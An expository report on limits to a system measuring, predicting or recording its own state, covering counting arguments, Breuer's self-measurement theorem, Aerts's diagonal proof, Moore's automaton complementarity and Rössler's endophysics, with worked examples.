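# Physical limits on a system measuring or recording its own complete state

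## What it means for a system to record its own state

Several results in physics and the theory of computation limit what a system can measure, predict or store about itself. Physics textbooks mostly describe a system, such as a gas or a planet, as if the observer, instruments and records were outside it. The results on self-measurement treat the record as a physical part of the system, with its own state, and limit how much of the system, including itself, the record can describe.

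*Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems* (Fields, Glazebrook and Levin, 2024) defines a system as a collection of features that can take various values. A state assigns a particular value to each feature. The whole state is everything that distinguishes one condition of the system from another at a given moment, including the state of any observer inside the system. *Information Systems Self-description and Quantum Measurement Problem* allows the observer to be a human brain or an automatic device, as long as its final state correlates with the incoming data. The record is the feature that carries this correlation, such as the position of a pointer or the charge in a memory chip.

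Gonda, Fankhauser and De les Coves (2026) point out in *The View from Within* that reading a record requires background knowledge, both of the interaction that produced it and of the possible states of the recording device beforehand, which they call the ready state. For example, someone who doesn't know whether a page was blank this morning can't tell which marks on it are new. Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, gives the example of an encrypted video of a falling tree that the scientist cannot decrypt. The video is correlated with the tree, but the scientist who watches it has not observed the tree falling.

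An internal observer is part of the system it observes, while an external observer is entirely separate from it. Svozil (1996), in *Time generated by intrinsic observers*, describes the external position as a "God's eye" view, from which one can look without changing anything. No observer can take that position for the universe as a whole, but a second computer comes close to it when reading out a laptop's memory.

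### Four tasks

"Knowing one's own state" can refer to at least four different tasks, and a proof about one establishes little about the others without further argument.

To measure its own complete present state, a system must hold a record that fixes its whole state at that same moment, including the record itself. Thomas Breuer proved in *The impossibility of accurate state self-measurements* (1995) that no observer can distinguish all present states of a system containing it. Recording a complete present state can also be impossible when the object is separate from the observer. In the model world of *Epistemic Horizons From Deterministic Laws* (2024), which contains only classical particles, an observer can never encode an object's full, previously unknown state while the object is still in that state, because the measuring steps disturb the object.

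Recording a past state looks easier than recording the present one, because a record of the system as it was a minute ago need not describe itself as it is now. Ordinary memory works this way, and *On the Relation between the Psychological and Thermodynamic Arrows of Time* (2013) argues that even a completely reversible memory must align with the thermodynamic arrow of time.

Predicting a future state means recording it before it occurs. Wolpert showed that observation, prediction and recollection fit one mathematical form, in which someone sets up a device, asks it a yes-or-no question, and checks the answer against the world. The shared form makes it easy to miss that a forecast, unlike a memory, can alter the event it concerns.

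Holding a description of one's own design is another matter altogether, and here the news is good. A design is the rule by which a system works, for instance the source code of a program. Svozil (2016), in *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation*, proves that any system capable of universal computation (able to run any program) can contain a complete description of its own. The proof is short:

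1. For every number $y$ there is a program, $r(y)$, that prints $y$ whatever its input, and a computer can work out $r(y)$ from $y$.
2. The recursion theorem, a standard result about programs, guarantees that for any such computable recipe $r$ there is some program $n_0$ that behaves exactly like $r(n_0)$.
3. But $r(n_0)$ prints $n_0$. So $n_0$ prints $n_0$, its own complete description.

A program can reproduce its own code because the code stays fixed while the program runs, whereas its whole state changes at every step. But having the code isn't always enough to predict what the program will do. Svozil stresses that determinism doesn't guarantee predictability: each step follows strictly from the last, yet no general procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop.

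### One memory cell

A computer's "complete state" is ambiguous because it can mean either the stored bits or the physical charges that represent them. Each cell of main memory has a capacitor, which stores charge, and a transistor that connects it to a wire. According to a lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare, a voltage above a certain threshold counts as a 1 and anything else counts as a 0. To read the cell, the circuit brings the wire to a middle voltage and connects the capacitor. This shifts the wire's voltage slightly, by perhaps a few tens of millivolts, and an amplifier turns the direction of the shift into a bit. Reading wipes the cell, so the circuit must write the bit back. Charge also leaks away, so memory standards require a refresh every 64 milliseconds, according to *Experimental Characterization, Optimization, and Recovery of Data Retention Errors* (2018).

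The bit is the cell's logical state. The microstate is the exact physical condition of every particle in the cell, including the position of each electron and the motion of each atom. The microstate can change while the bit stays the same. In the experiment reported in *In-Memory AM Demodulation Using an All-Silicon Independent-Dual-Gate Gain-Cell Memory* (2026), the storage node has a capacitance of only about 7.7 attofarads, so one stray electron shifts its voltage by roughly 20 millivolts and produces a distinct step in the current. Each step marks a new microstate, but a stored 1 remained clearly separate from a stored 0 after 1,000 seconds.

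Sagawa (2013), in *Thermodynamic and Logical Reversibilities Revisited*, gives the general picture. Take all the microstates a memory could be in, and divide them into regions that do not overlap, one region for each logical state. Entropy then puts a number on what remains unknown. If the possible states have probabilities $p_i$, the entropy is $-\sum p_i \ln p_i$. That comes to zero when one state is certain, and to $\ln 2$, or one bit, for a fair coin. For a memory the total splits in two:

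entropy of the microstate = entropy of the logical state + average entropy of the microstate once the logical state is known

Reading out every bit of a computer removes the first term on the right and leaves the second untouched. An engineer who has a perfect backup of a machine's memory has its complete logical state and almost nothing of its microstate. (How tightly the entropy of bits connects with the entropy of heat is a question with a large literature, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Information Processing and Thermodynamic Entropy* records. The definitions here don't depend on the answer.)

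### Counting

The simplest limit on self-recording is storage capacity. Sagawa notes that two bits have four possible values and one bit has two, so any rule that turns two bits into one must send different inputs to the same output. A system of $N$ bits has $2^N$ states, and a record of $k$ bits inside it has $2^k$ values. When $k$ is less than $N$, at least one value of the record must correspond to more than one state of the system, so the record cannot distinguish every state.

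If $N = 10$ and $k = 4$, the system has 1,024 states and the record has 16 values, so each value leaves 64 states open on average. A faster or cleverer recording method doesn't change this. Compression doesn't help either, because a scheme that shortens the descriptions of some states runs out of short descriptions for others.

The argument assumes that all $2^N$ states can occur. If fewer can, a system may be able to record its own complete state. Suppose an eight-bit machine keeps four bits blank and then copies its other four bits into them. After the copying, only 16 of its 256 states are possible, and the four-bit record identifies which one the machine is in. This requires a ready state, meaning that half the memory had to be blank beforehand, and whoever reads the record has to know that it was. A machine whose memory could start in any state cannot record itself this way.

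A computer's memory is far too small to describe the microstate of its own particles, because each logical bit it stores takes up a vast number of microstates. Fields and colleagues make a similar argument in a quantum setting. They argue that a measuring arrangement that reads a certain number of bits takes more bits than that to build, so it cannot count its own parts. Their wider conclusions, such as that systems cannot in general test their models of themselves, also depend on the rest of their quantum framework.

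### A machine that defeats its own forecast

The other basic argument does not depend on storage space. It uses a machine with a screen and two lamps, one red and one green. At noon the screen must show which lamp the machine will light at 12:01, but the designer has wired the lamps to the screen so that the machine lights whichever colour the screen does not show.

1. Suppose the screen shows "red" at noon. The switch lights the green lamp, and the forecast is wrong.
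2. Suppose it shows "green". The switch lights the red lamp, and the forecast is wrong again.
3. The screen has nothing else to show. Whatever computation stands behind it, the forecast fails.

Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, discusses much the same box of lights and traces the idea to a 1965 paper by Michael Scriven and an earlier one by Karl Popper. She points out that the device is ordinary, since anyone can write a deterministic program that takes in a 0 or a 1 and outputs the other. A faster computer behind the screen would not help, because the lamps respond only after the screen shows its result, however long that takes.

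This is a diagonal argument, a proof that takes any list or device proposed as complete and constructs an item that the list omits or the device gets wrong. The name comes from Georg Cantor's proof that no list contains every infinite sequence of 0s and 1s. If the listed sequences are the rows of a table, with $g(a,b)$ as the entry in row $a$ and column $b$, then flipping each entry on the diagonal gives a new sequence $u(a) = \delta(g(a,a))$, where $\delta$ swaps 0 and 1. If $u$ were row $c$ of the table, its entry number $c$ would have to equal both $g(c,c)$ and the flipped value of $g(c,c)$, which is impossible, so $u$ is not in the table.

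The argument depends on $\delta$, a step whose output always differs from its input. In the lamp machine, $\delta$ is the reversing switch. Svozil applies the same scheme to measurement by letting $\delta$ stand for disturbance, assuming that measuring a property always changes it. He grants that in classical physics one could make the disturbance as small as one liked, which greatly weakens the argument there.

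Syrakos (2024), in *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability*, thinks the puzzle proves only that nobody can make a prediction while acting to falsify it. That seems right about the single machine, since its screen is correct every time once the switch is removed. But the puzzle still shows that no forecasting part can work in every machine that somebody might build around it.

The lamp machine has two possible outputs and its screen has two values, so its failure to predict the lamp does not come from a shortage of room. The negation argument in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) holds even in a universe with finitely many states, and even for predictors with more than ordinary computing power. Adding blank memory outside the system fixes a shortage of room, but it does not help when a forecast affects what it predicts. An external observer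 who knows the lamp machine's wiring and sees its screen can predict the lamp if the observer keeps the prediction secret.

### Quantum vocabulary

A quantum bit, or qubit, can be in state 0, state 1, or a superposition of the two, $a|0\rangle + b|1\rangle$. Reading it gives 0 with probability $|a|^2$ and 1 with probability $|b|^2$.

Two systems are entangled when their joint state does not factor into a state of one and a state of the other. In the state $(|00\rangle + |11\rangle)/\sqrt{2}$, the readings of the two qubits always agree, but neither qubit has its own superposition that would explain the agreement.

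A system's evolution is reversible when different states never merge, so that the process could in principle run backwards. In quantum theory, every isolated system evolves this way between measurements. Erasing a bit is logically irreversible because 0 and 1 both become 0, and the information about which value the bit held passes into the surroundings.

Making a record can be reversible. Sagawa's example is the controlled-NOT gate, which flips a second bit if the first is 1. If the second bit starts at 0, 00 stays 00 and 10 becomes 11, so the second bit holds a copy of the first. If the first qubit is instead in a superposition $a|0\rangle + b|1\rangle$, the same gate produces the entangled state $a|00\rangle + b|11\rangle$ rather than two copies, and the first qubit no longer has its original state.

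Neither the counting argument nor the lamp machine relied on any of this physics. Gonda and colleagues distinguish their results from such arguments because the limits they find depend on the interactions and starting information that a particular physical theory allows. This leaves open whether the physical limits on self-knowledge are the logical limits expressed in terms of particles and qubits, or whether the laws of physics prevent a system from knowing something about itself that logic alone would allow.

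## Breuer's theorem on measuring the whole one belongs to

Thomas Breuer's 1995 theorem reaches much the same conclusion as the counting argument but does not rely on counting. It applies to any system that contains its own observer. In *The impossibility of accurate state self-measurements*, Breuer claims that it holds for both classical and quantum systems, whether they change deterministically or at random.

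Let $W$ be the set of possible states of the whole system and $O$ the set of possible states of the observer. Because the observer is part of the system, each whole state $w$ determines an observer state $r(w)$, called the restriction of $w$ to the observer. If the system is a laboratory and the observer is a voltmeter in it, $r$ maps a complete description of the laboratory to the state of the voltmeter.

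Anyone who reads the voltmeter has to infer the state of the laboratory from the state of the meter. The inference map $I$ represents this step by assigning to each observer state $o$ the set $I(o)$ of whole states consistent with the reading. *Irreversibility, Information and Randomness in Quantum Measurements* (2012) obtains this map by inverting the restriction, and *Information Constraints in Quantum Measurements and State Collapse* (2010) notes that the inverse can be ambiguous, since one observer state may correspond to many whole states. A measurement of the whole is exact when $I(o)$ contains a single state.

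The theorem has two assumptions:

- **Proper inclusion.** At least two different whole states $w_1$ and $w_2$ have $r(w_1) = r(w_2)$. This holds whenever something outside the observer can change while the observer stays as it is.
- **Consistency.** Every whole state in $I(o)$ is one in which the observer is in state $o$. Someone who reads 5 volts should not conclude that the laboratory is in a state where the voltmeter reads 7.

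### The proof

Suppose an observer could measure every whole state exactly. Then for each $w$ there is some observer state $o$ with $I(o) = \{w\}$.

1. Proper inclusion supplies two different whole states, $w_1$ and $w_2$, with the same observer state. Call that observer state $o^*$.
2. By the supposition, some observer state $o_1$ has $I(o_1) = \{w_1\}$, and some observer state $o_2$ has $I(o_2) = \{w_2\}$.
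3. Since $w_1$ belongs to $I(o_1)$, consistency gives $r(w_1) = o_1$. In the same way, $r(w_2) = o_2$.
4. But $r(w_1)$ and $r(w_2)$ are both $o^*$, so $o_1 = o_2 = o^*$.
5. Then $I(o^*)$ equals both $\{w_1\}$ and $\{w_2\}$, which makes $w_1$ and $w_2$ the same state. Line 1 said they were different.

No observer can exactly measure every state of the whole it belongs to. Mayburov (2002), in *Quantum Measurement Problem and Systems Selfdescription in Operators Algebras Formalism*, gives a form of the theorem in which the observer cannot distinguish two states of the whole if they restrict to the same observer state.

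The proof doesn't use a law of motion, so it holds whether or not the world is deterministic. A random process may determine which state the voltmeter ends up in, but the inference starts only once the voltmeter is in that state. The proof needs only two sets and a map from one to the other, which both classical and quantum physics provide.

The theorem covers only present states because its proof relies on the consistency condition. Suppose the voltmeter reads 5 now, and this reading records the state of the laboratory this morning, when the voltmeter read 0. The inferred state has the observer's part reading 0, but that part now reads 5. The record is accurate, but it breaks the consistency condition, so line 3 of the proof no longer follows. A forecast breaks the condition in the same way.

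### A world of three bits

Take a world that consists of three bits, with the first bit as the record. If all eight states can occur, the inference map is:

| Record | Whole states it leaves open |
|---|---|
| 0 | 000, 001, 010, 011 |
| 1 | 100, 101, 110, 111 |

Eight states make 28 pairs. The record separates the two states in the 16 pairs that differ in the first bit, but not in the other 12. The first bit is the record itself, so the observer has learned nothing about the other two bits, which make up the rest of its world.

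Now suppose the second and third bits always equal the first. Only 000 and 111 can occur, so a record of 0 means 000 and a record of 1 means 111. The observer has measured its whole world exactly, including itself. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because proper inclusion fails when no two possible states share a record.

Weaker correlations let the observer infer less. If the world always contains an even number of 1s, the possible states are 000, 011, 101 and 110, and each value of the record is compatible with two of them. The observer can then tell whether the other two bits agree (record 0) or differ (record 1), but not their values.

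The observer has to know about the correlation from a source other than its record. If the correlation failed and the world changed from 000 to 001, the record would still be 0, so the observer would wrongly infer 000 and could not discover the error from its record.

### An exact copy of an earlier state

A larger machine has $m$ data bits and $m$ memory bits, and the memory starts blank. The machine copies its data into the memory. With $m = 3$ and data 101, the state of the whole machine changes from 101000 to 101101.

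After the copying, the memory holds 101, which is enough to reconstruct the entire earlier state, 101000, because whoever reads the record knows that the memory was blank. Each of the eight possible earlier states produces a different record, so the copy loses no information. Before the copying, the memory was at 000 whatever the data were, so its contents could not be used to distinguish the eight states.

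Breuer's theorem does not forbid this because the case does not meet the consistency condition. The memory now reads 101, and the state it describes is one in which the memory read 000. (The copy also fixes the machine's present state, 101101. As with the eight-bit machine described earlier, this is possible because proper inclusion fails.)

The memory must start in the ready state for this to work. Suppose instead that it could have started with any contents, and that the machine copies with one controlled-NOT gate for each data bit. Data 101 and old memory contents 011 then give a final memory of 110, and so do seven other combinations. The eight possible records cannot distinguish all 64 possible earlier states. Breuer's theorem does not cover records of the past, but the counting argument still applies to them.

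The exact copy also goes out of date as soon as the data bits change. A second copy needs a second supply of blank bits, and producing them takes energy.

### Is it only counting?

Several restatements of the theorem make it sound like a repeat of the counting argument. *Information Systems Self-description and Quantum Measurement Problem* attributes the result to the observer having fewer degrees of freedom (independent ways in which it can vary) than the whole, and Mayburov finds the classical case easy to understand for the same reason. This explanation is right for three bits. In a finite world where every state can occur, the theorem adds to the counting argument only by identifying which states the record fails to separate.

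The two arguments give different results when the number of states is infinite. Suppose the world is a point in a square, with coordinates $x$ and $y$ between 0 and 1, and the observer is the coordinate $x$. Two numbers can be stored as one by interleaving their digits, so that 0.25 and 0.71 become 0.2751. (Some numbers have two decimal forms, such as 0.5 and 0.4999..., so we choose one form for each.) An external observer whose record is one real number could therefore store any point of the square exactly. The counting argument does not rule out $x$ doing the same from inside.

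Breuer's theorem does give a reason. The points (0.25, 0.71) and (0.25, 0.72) have the same $x$, so $x$ cannot distinguish them. The trouble is that an internal record is not free to take whatever value the code requires, since it is part of what the code describes. For $x$ to hold the interleaved code of the point $(x, y)$, its even-numbered digits must spell out $y$ and its odd-numbered digits must spell out $x$ itself. Take $y$ = 0.7139... and choose 2 as the first digit of $x$. Every later digit then follows:

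$$x = 0.27717319\ldots$$

Interleaving $x = 2771...$ with $y = 7139...$ gives $27717319...$, which is $x$ again. At this point of the square, the record contains a complete description of the whole, including the record itself. For each $y$, only ten values of $x$ work, one for each choice of first digit. A system can therefore contain an exact description of its own present state in special cases, but the theorem rules out an observer that can do so in every case.

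No real pointer holds infinitely many digits, so the example has little bearing on instruments. But it shows that limited storage is not the only obstacle to self-measurement.

A better complaint is that the theorem follows almost immediately from proper inclusion. If something can vary without affecting the observer at all, the observer obviously doesn't know about it. This is fair, but the theorem is still useful because it makes clear which assumptions one has to drop to escape it, as the correlated bits and the blank memory both do. The result is also less obvious in quantum theory, where two states of the whole can be as different as the theory allows and still leave the observer's part exactly the same.

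### Quantum correlations between an observer and its object

For quantum systems, Breuer takes the restriction to be the partial trace, which reduces the joint state of two systems to the part that determines the statistics of measurements on one of them. According to Mayburov, the theorem does not single out this choice for every quantum system, so Breuer had to assume it.

Mayburov's example is an observer who measures a particle that has two possible states. If the particle starts in a superposition, the interaction leaves the pair in the entangled state $a|00\rangle + b|11\rangle$, where the first symbol stands for the particle and the second for the observer's memory. With equal weights, consider these three joint states:

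- the superposition $(|00\rangle + |11\rangle)/\sqrt{2}$
- the superposition $(|00\rangle - |11\rangle)/\sqrt{2}$
- a mixture, in which the pair is in $|00\rangle$ or in $|11\rangle$ with equal probability and there is no superposition.

The partial trace gives the memory the same state in all three cases, an equal mixture of 0 and 1. By Breuer's theorem, the observer cannot distinguish the three cases.

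An external observer can. Mayburov describes a quantity that belongs to the particle and the memory jointly:

$$B = |00\rangle\langle 11| + |11\rangle\langle 00|$$

Measuring $B$ always gives +1 in the superposition with the plus sign and −1 in the one with the minus sign. In the mixture, the results average 0. Mayburov argues that the internal observer can't make this measurement on itself because $B$ does not commute with the quantity that carries the observer's own result. When two quantities don't commute, measuring one generally disturbs the other.

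Breuer draws the corollary that no observer can measure the EPR correlations between itself and an outside system, named after a 1935 paper by Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen on entangled pairs. The observer can still look at the particle again and find that it agrees with the observer's memory, but it would find the same agreement in all three joint states. It cannot establish whether the joint state is a superposition, so it may systematically mistake a superposition for a mixture. *Subjective decoherence in quantum measurements* (1996) calls this subjective decoherence.

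One difficulty concerns single runs of the experiment. In the mixture, each run has a definite outcome, so in a run where the memory holds 0, its state is 0. In the superposition, the partial trace gives the memory the half-and-half state in every run. The two restricted states then differ, and the theorem no longer applies. Mayburov reports that Breuer made this point, and that it prevents the theorem from explaining why observers see definite results. Mayburov replies that the observer could notice the difference only if some quantity on the observer's own side had a different average in the two cases, and none does. The corollary is therefore well supported for statistics over many runs, but its meaning for a single run depends on what one takes the observer's state in that run to be.

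### Aerts's diagonal proof

In *Undecidable classical properties of observers* (2005), the physicist Sven Aerts gave a diagonal argument for a conclusion similar to Breuer's. He considers an observer that examines itself, and does not assume that it is a small part of something larger.

Breuer calls a property classical when a yes-or-no test for it has a predetermined answer. Whether a Geiger counter fired in the past second is an example. The outcome of a measurement has to be a classical property of the observer, since anyone who rereads the outcome must get the same answer.

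Aerts describes observation by a map $o(s, m)$ whose value is "yes" or "no", where $s$ is the state of the observed system and $m$ is the initial state of the observer. In the map's three stages, the two systems interact to form a joint state, the joint state determines a new observer state, and the new observer state indicates an answer. An observer in state $m$ observes a classical property perfectly if the answer is right for every state $s$. The definition requires every state because even a gauge stuck on "yes" is right whenever the property is present.

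He also requires the observer to be inverse-complete, meaning that for every state $m$ that tests a classical property perfectly, the observer has another state, $\alpha(m)$, that always gives the opposite answer. He reasons that nobody has observed a property if the same reading would have appeared in its absence.

The proof then uses a classical property $a$ of the observer and a further property, $p_a$, that of observing $a$ perfectly. Can the observer find out whether it has $p_a$?

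1. Suppose it can. Then $o(m, m)$ is "yes" exactly when $m$ has $p_a$.
2. Inverse-completeness supplies the state $\alpha(m)$, which Aerts takes to lack $p_a$.
3. So when the observer is in state $\alpha(m)$ and examines itself, the answer must be "no".
4. That answer is correct, so the observation was perfect. Aerts concludes that $\alpha(m)$ has $p_a$ after all, and the answer should have been "yes".

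Aerts compares this with the liar paradox ("this sentence is false"). He identifies a state with the set of properties that hold in it, so an observer that cannot perfectly observe one of its own properties cannot perfectly observe its own state.

Line 2 seems to have a gap. Inverse-completeness guarantees a state that gives opposite answers to a test for $p_a$, but such a state need not lack $p_a$. In fact, under Aerts's preceding theorem, every state of such an observer has $p_a$. Line 4 has a similar flaw because it treats a correct answer about $p_a$ as a perfect observation of $a$.

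A simpler property avoids the problem. Let $d$ be the property that an observer has in state $s$ when $o(s, s)$ is "no", that is, when it would answer "no" on examining itself. Suppose some state $n$ tests for $d$ perfectly. Then for every $s$, $o(s, n)$ is "yes" exactly when $o(s, s)$ is "no". Setting $s = n$ makes $o(n, n)$ "yes" exactly when it is "no", so no such state exists. This is Cantor's argument again, with $o$ as the table. The argument requires $d$ to count as a genuine property of the observer, which seems reasonable because an external observer could test for it by letting the device examine an identical device in the same state, a form of self-examination that Aerts allows.

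Aerts saw his result as in close agreement with Breuer's, but the two rest on different assumptions. Breuer's theorem requires that something outside the record can vary while the record stays the same. It assumes nothing about yes-or-no answers or about reversing them. If the observer is the entire system and its entire state counts as the record, proper inclusion fails and Breuer's theorem does not apply. A stone would then count as a perfect record of itself. The diagonal argument still applies to any observer that has to give answers, because the answer must appear as one definite feature of the observer, and the observer may have a property that depends on that answer.

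A known correlation or a blank memory can restore what Breuer's observer lacks, but Aerts holds that no additional knowledge makes an undecidable property decidable. He concludes that some measurement outcomes must be uncertain in nature itself, but this does not follow from his proof. The proof shows that the observer cannot find the answer by examining itself, and the answer is still definite for anyone else.

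Hansen and Wolf (2018), in *The Measurement Problem Is the “Measurement” Problem*, object more generally to arguments about self-measurement. In such arguments, the observer has a state, which is a symbol in the language of a physical theory, and being in that state counts as having observed something. They doubt that any formal language can fully express what it is to have observed something. If none can, the contradictions that depend on this step are doubtful too. Hansen and Wolf offer this as a reason for concern, not a proof. The objection somewhat weakens claims about what a person could experience, but it has little bearing on the three-bit world or a memory chip, where a record is a physical feature and requires no experience.

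### Outside help and approximation

An external observer with three blank bits of its own can tell all eight states of the three-bit world apart. It could also check whether the device inside makes its observations correctly. Aerts points out that this second observer has the same limitation with regard to itself, as does a third who checks the second. This regress matters for a complete account of the universe, including all its observers, but it need not matter to an engineer who can use one machine to read the state of another.

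Approximate measurement avoids the theorem without outside help because it determines less than the whole state. Imagine a world of one million bits in which 20 bits form a counter that always shows how many of the other 999,980 bits are 1. Twenty bits have 1,048,576 possible values, enough to represent every possible count. Adding the 1s in the counter itself to the count gives the exact number of 1s in the whole world. Most readings still leave open an enormous number of arrangements of those 1s. Similarly, a thermometer inside a sealed box can give the temperature of the box that contains it while revealing almost nothing about the individual molecules.

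Aerts likewise accepts that real observers can observe many properties perfectly with a high probability of success. But on his account, an observer can't establish by its own observation that it has succeeded.

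## Automata observed from inside, and the idea of endophysics

The observers in Breuer's and Aerts's proofs belong to the system they observe. In 1956 the American mathematician Edward Moore showed that a completely separate observer can also fail to identify a machine's state, if the observer can learn about the machine only by pressing its keys. According to Svozil's *Computational universes*, Moore was puzzled by quantum complementarity, in which measuring a particle's position, for example, rules out an exact measurement of its velocity. He wanted a finite machine with fixed rules that behaved the same way.

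### Moore's machine

Moore's machine is a finite automaton, meaning that it has a limited number of states and each input moves it between them by a fixed rule. It has two keys, 0 and 1, and a display whose digit depends on the current state. Calude and Calude (2002), in *Automata*, describe the machine Moore used:

| Current state | Display | Next state after key 0 | Next state after key 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
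| 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The experimenter has this table but does not know the starting state. Here is what the display shows, before the first key and after each key, for two sequences of three keys:

| Starting state | Keys 0, 1, 0 | Keys 1, 0, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 |
| 2 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 |
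| 4 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |

The sequence 0, 1, 0 shows whether the machine started in state 2 but gives identical readings for states 1 and 3. The sequence 1, 0, 1 shows whether it started in state 3 but gives identical readings for states 1 and 2.

Suppose the machine starts in state 1. The display shows 0, which rules out state 4. If the experimenter presses key 0, the display changes to 1, which rules out state 2 as the starting state. The machine is now in state 4, where it would also be if it had started in state 3, so no later key press can distinguish those two starting states. If the experimenter presses key 1 first, the display stays at 0, which rules out state 3 as the starting state. But the machine is now in state 3, where it would also be if it had started in state 2. To identify state 1, the experimenter must rule out both state 2 and state 3, but ruling out either one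 makes it impossible to rule out the other.

Every experiment has to begin with one of the two keys, and each key merges two of the starting states. So no single experiment can identify every starting state, even though for any given pair, some experiment can tell the two apart. Choosing later keys based on what the display has shown does not help, because the first press has already merged two states.

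The experimenter knows which state the machine is in now. If the display changes from 0 to 1 when the experimenter presses key 0, for instance, the machine is in state 4. Moore's limit therefore concerns the machine's past, whereas Breuer's theorem concerns the present and allows exact records of the past. The two results don't conflict, because Moore's experimenter is outside the machine and has no earlier copy of its state.

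An experimenter with a second machine in the same starting state could avoid the difficulty by pressing 0 on one machine and 1 on the other. Svozil notes that Moore distinguished experiments on a single machine from experiments on many identical copies, and that complementarity appears only with a single machine.

### Physics from within

The physicist David Finkelstein rediscovered Moore's paper and, in a 1983 article with S. R. Finkelstein, named the effect computational complementarity. In Finkelstein's automaton, every measurement changed the state it measured. *Factory of realities* (2016) compares the logic of the properties accessible to an experimenter in this automaton with the logic of a spin-1/2 particle, such as an electron.

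The German biochemist Otto Rössler, known for his work on chaos theory, was interested in the broader problem of what physics looks like to someone who is part of the world it describes. According to a description of Rössler's book on the site Wordtrade, Finkelstein coined the name "endophysics", meaning physics from within, in a letter to Rössler. Exophysics is the view from outside. A letter in *My Struggles with the Block Universe* (2014), a collection of the physicist Christopher Fuchs's correspondence, reports that Hans Primas credited the distinction to Rössler and Finkelstein but used the terms differently from Finkelstein.

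The idea has roots in two papers Roger Boscovich published in 1755, one on space and time and the other on space and time "as they are recognized ...". The difference matters because if every object, including rulers, grew in the same proportion overnight, we could not detect the change with a ruler. Svozil also cites Tommaso Toffoli's 1978 paper, *The Role of the Observer in Uniform Systems*, as an early treatment of observers embedded in what they observe.

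Rössler held that only someone outside a nontrivial universe can describe it completely, as a programmer can describe a simulated one. People inside would generally find different laws from those an outsider would find. Since we can't leave our own universe, he proposed building model worlds that contain an explicit observer, described down to its smallest parts, and comparing the views from inside and outside. Physicists published a model of this kind, made of classical particles, in 2026.

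Rössler's main example was chaos, in which tiny differences in the starting state grow until they change the outcome. In *Chaos and Endophysics* (1992), he argued that a chaotic future is unpredictable from inside even under Newton's laws, and that only someone running the system on a computer can escape this unpredictability. This is right about the simulation, because a programmer can restart it from the same stored digits and get the same result. But the inhabitants of a simulated world could still find the right laws, even if they couldn't measure their starting state well enough to use them.

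### Svozil's sealed box

Svozil gave endophysics a more exact form. He calls an internal observer intrinsic and an external one extrinsic. He assumes a mechanistic world, meaning one that has a finite description and where every event has a cause. Such a world is equivalent to a computation, so theorems about computers apply to it.

Svozil's *Undecidability everywhere?* presents complementarity as a game. Svozil tells the reader exactly how an automaton works, chooses its starting state in secret, and hands it over in a sealed box with a keyboard and a display. The reader has to find the starting state but may not open or copy the box, because only an external observer could do those things to a world.

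His simplest automaton has three states and three keys. Pressing key 1 amounts to guessing that the machine is in state 1. The display shows 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one, and either way the machine moves to the guessed state. If it starts in state 2 and the reader presses key 1, the display shows 0 and the machine goes to state 1. The reader then knows that it was in state 2 or 3 but can never find out which.

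Calude and Calude distinguish two grades of complementarity, which the two automata illustrate. In Moore's machine, no single experiment can tell state 1 from every other state. In Svozil's, each state's own key is an experiment that identifies it, but the reader has to choose a key without knowing the state.

The machine resembles a quantum system in which statements about it an experimenter can test. Pressing key 1 tests "it was in state 1". Pressing key 3 tests "it was in state 3", and therefore also "it was in state 1 or 2". In ordinary logic, "state 1" implies "state 1 or 2", but Svozil's scheme omits this implication because no experiment on this machine tests both statements. The resulting logic has the same structure as that of statements about an electron's spin along three different directions, where measuring the spin along one direction randomises it along the others.

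Svozil describes a four-state automaton and writes that if experimenters ever found a physical system like it, they would have to abandon quantum mechanics. The automaton has two useful input sequences. The first singles out states 1 and 2 but can't tell 3 from 4, and the second singles out states 3 and 4 but can't tell 1 from 2. The first can confirm that "state 1" implies "state 1 or 2", and the second can confirm that "state 1 or 2" implies "not state 4". No experiment can confirm that "state 1" implies "not state 4", even though this follows from the two testable implications.

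Calling this a view from inside is odd, because the player is not part of the box. In this report's terms, the player is an external observer with restricted access. The game models a real internal observer only if that observer faces the same two prohibitions. Svozil assumes that it does, but does not derive this from the observer's position.

The ban on copying matters most for reversible machines, which Svozil studies in *Finite automata models of quantized systems* as a closer analogy to quantum mechanics. A player could get an answer from a reversible automaton, then run it backwards to its starting state to ask the other question, but Svozil points out in *Computational universes* that running everything backwards also erases the first answer. For a classical machine, this depends on his rule against copying. A player with one blank bit could copy the answer with a controlled-NOT gate,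 run the machine back, and keep the copy, so the classical automaton imitates the quantum particle only if the player has no spare bit. The same method fails for a qubit in a superposition, because the gate entangles it with the copy.

### What is proved, and how physicists took it

Moore's theorem is a proof about finite machines, and anyone can check it from the tables above. Svozil also reports that an automaton can reproduce the logic of any finite part of quantum theory, with some exceptions. He says a finite automaton cannot reproduce the continuous range of directions along which one can measure an electron's spin, or contextuality, the dependence of a quantum result on which other measurements accompany it.

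Calude and Calude point to a deeper difference between automata and quantum systems. Anyone who opens the box finds that the automaton was in one definite state all along. The same cannot be assumed of quantum systems, because Simon Kochen and Ernst Specker proved in 1967 that a quantum system cannot in general have predetermined answers to every possible measurement that don't depend on what else is measured. Moore's machine therefore shows that complementarity can arise in a deterministic world, but not that quantum uncertainty results from hidden machinery.

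Svozil's larger, more speculative claim is that if the universe is a computation, its inhabitants cannot avoid complementarity, because a universal computer can run any finite automaton. The premise has no empirical confirmation, which Svozil says it needs. Even if it is true, the argument shows only that such a universe can contain machines like Moore's. The universe can also contain machines that display the number of their current state and never merge states, and the argument does not determine which kind its elementary particles would resemble.

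Physicists have mostly left the programme alone. Svozil writes that the study of Moore's experiments lost its connection with physics and became a branch of algebra. Most physicists, in Svozil's experience, treat a question they can't answer as a challenge for later, not as a sign that something is unknowable. He also passes on a story about Kurt Gödel, whose incompleteness theorem Rössler cited as the first example of endophysics. When the physicist John Wheeler asked him how the theorem related to quantum uncertainty, Gödel got angry and threw him out of his office. (Wheeler confirmed the story to Svozil.)

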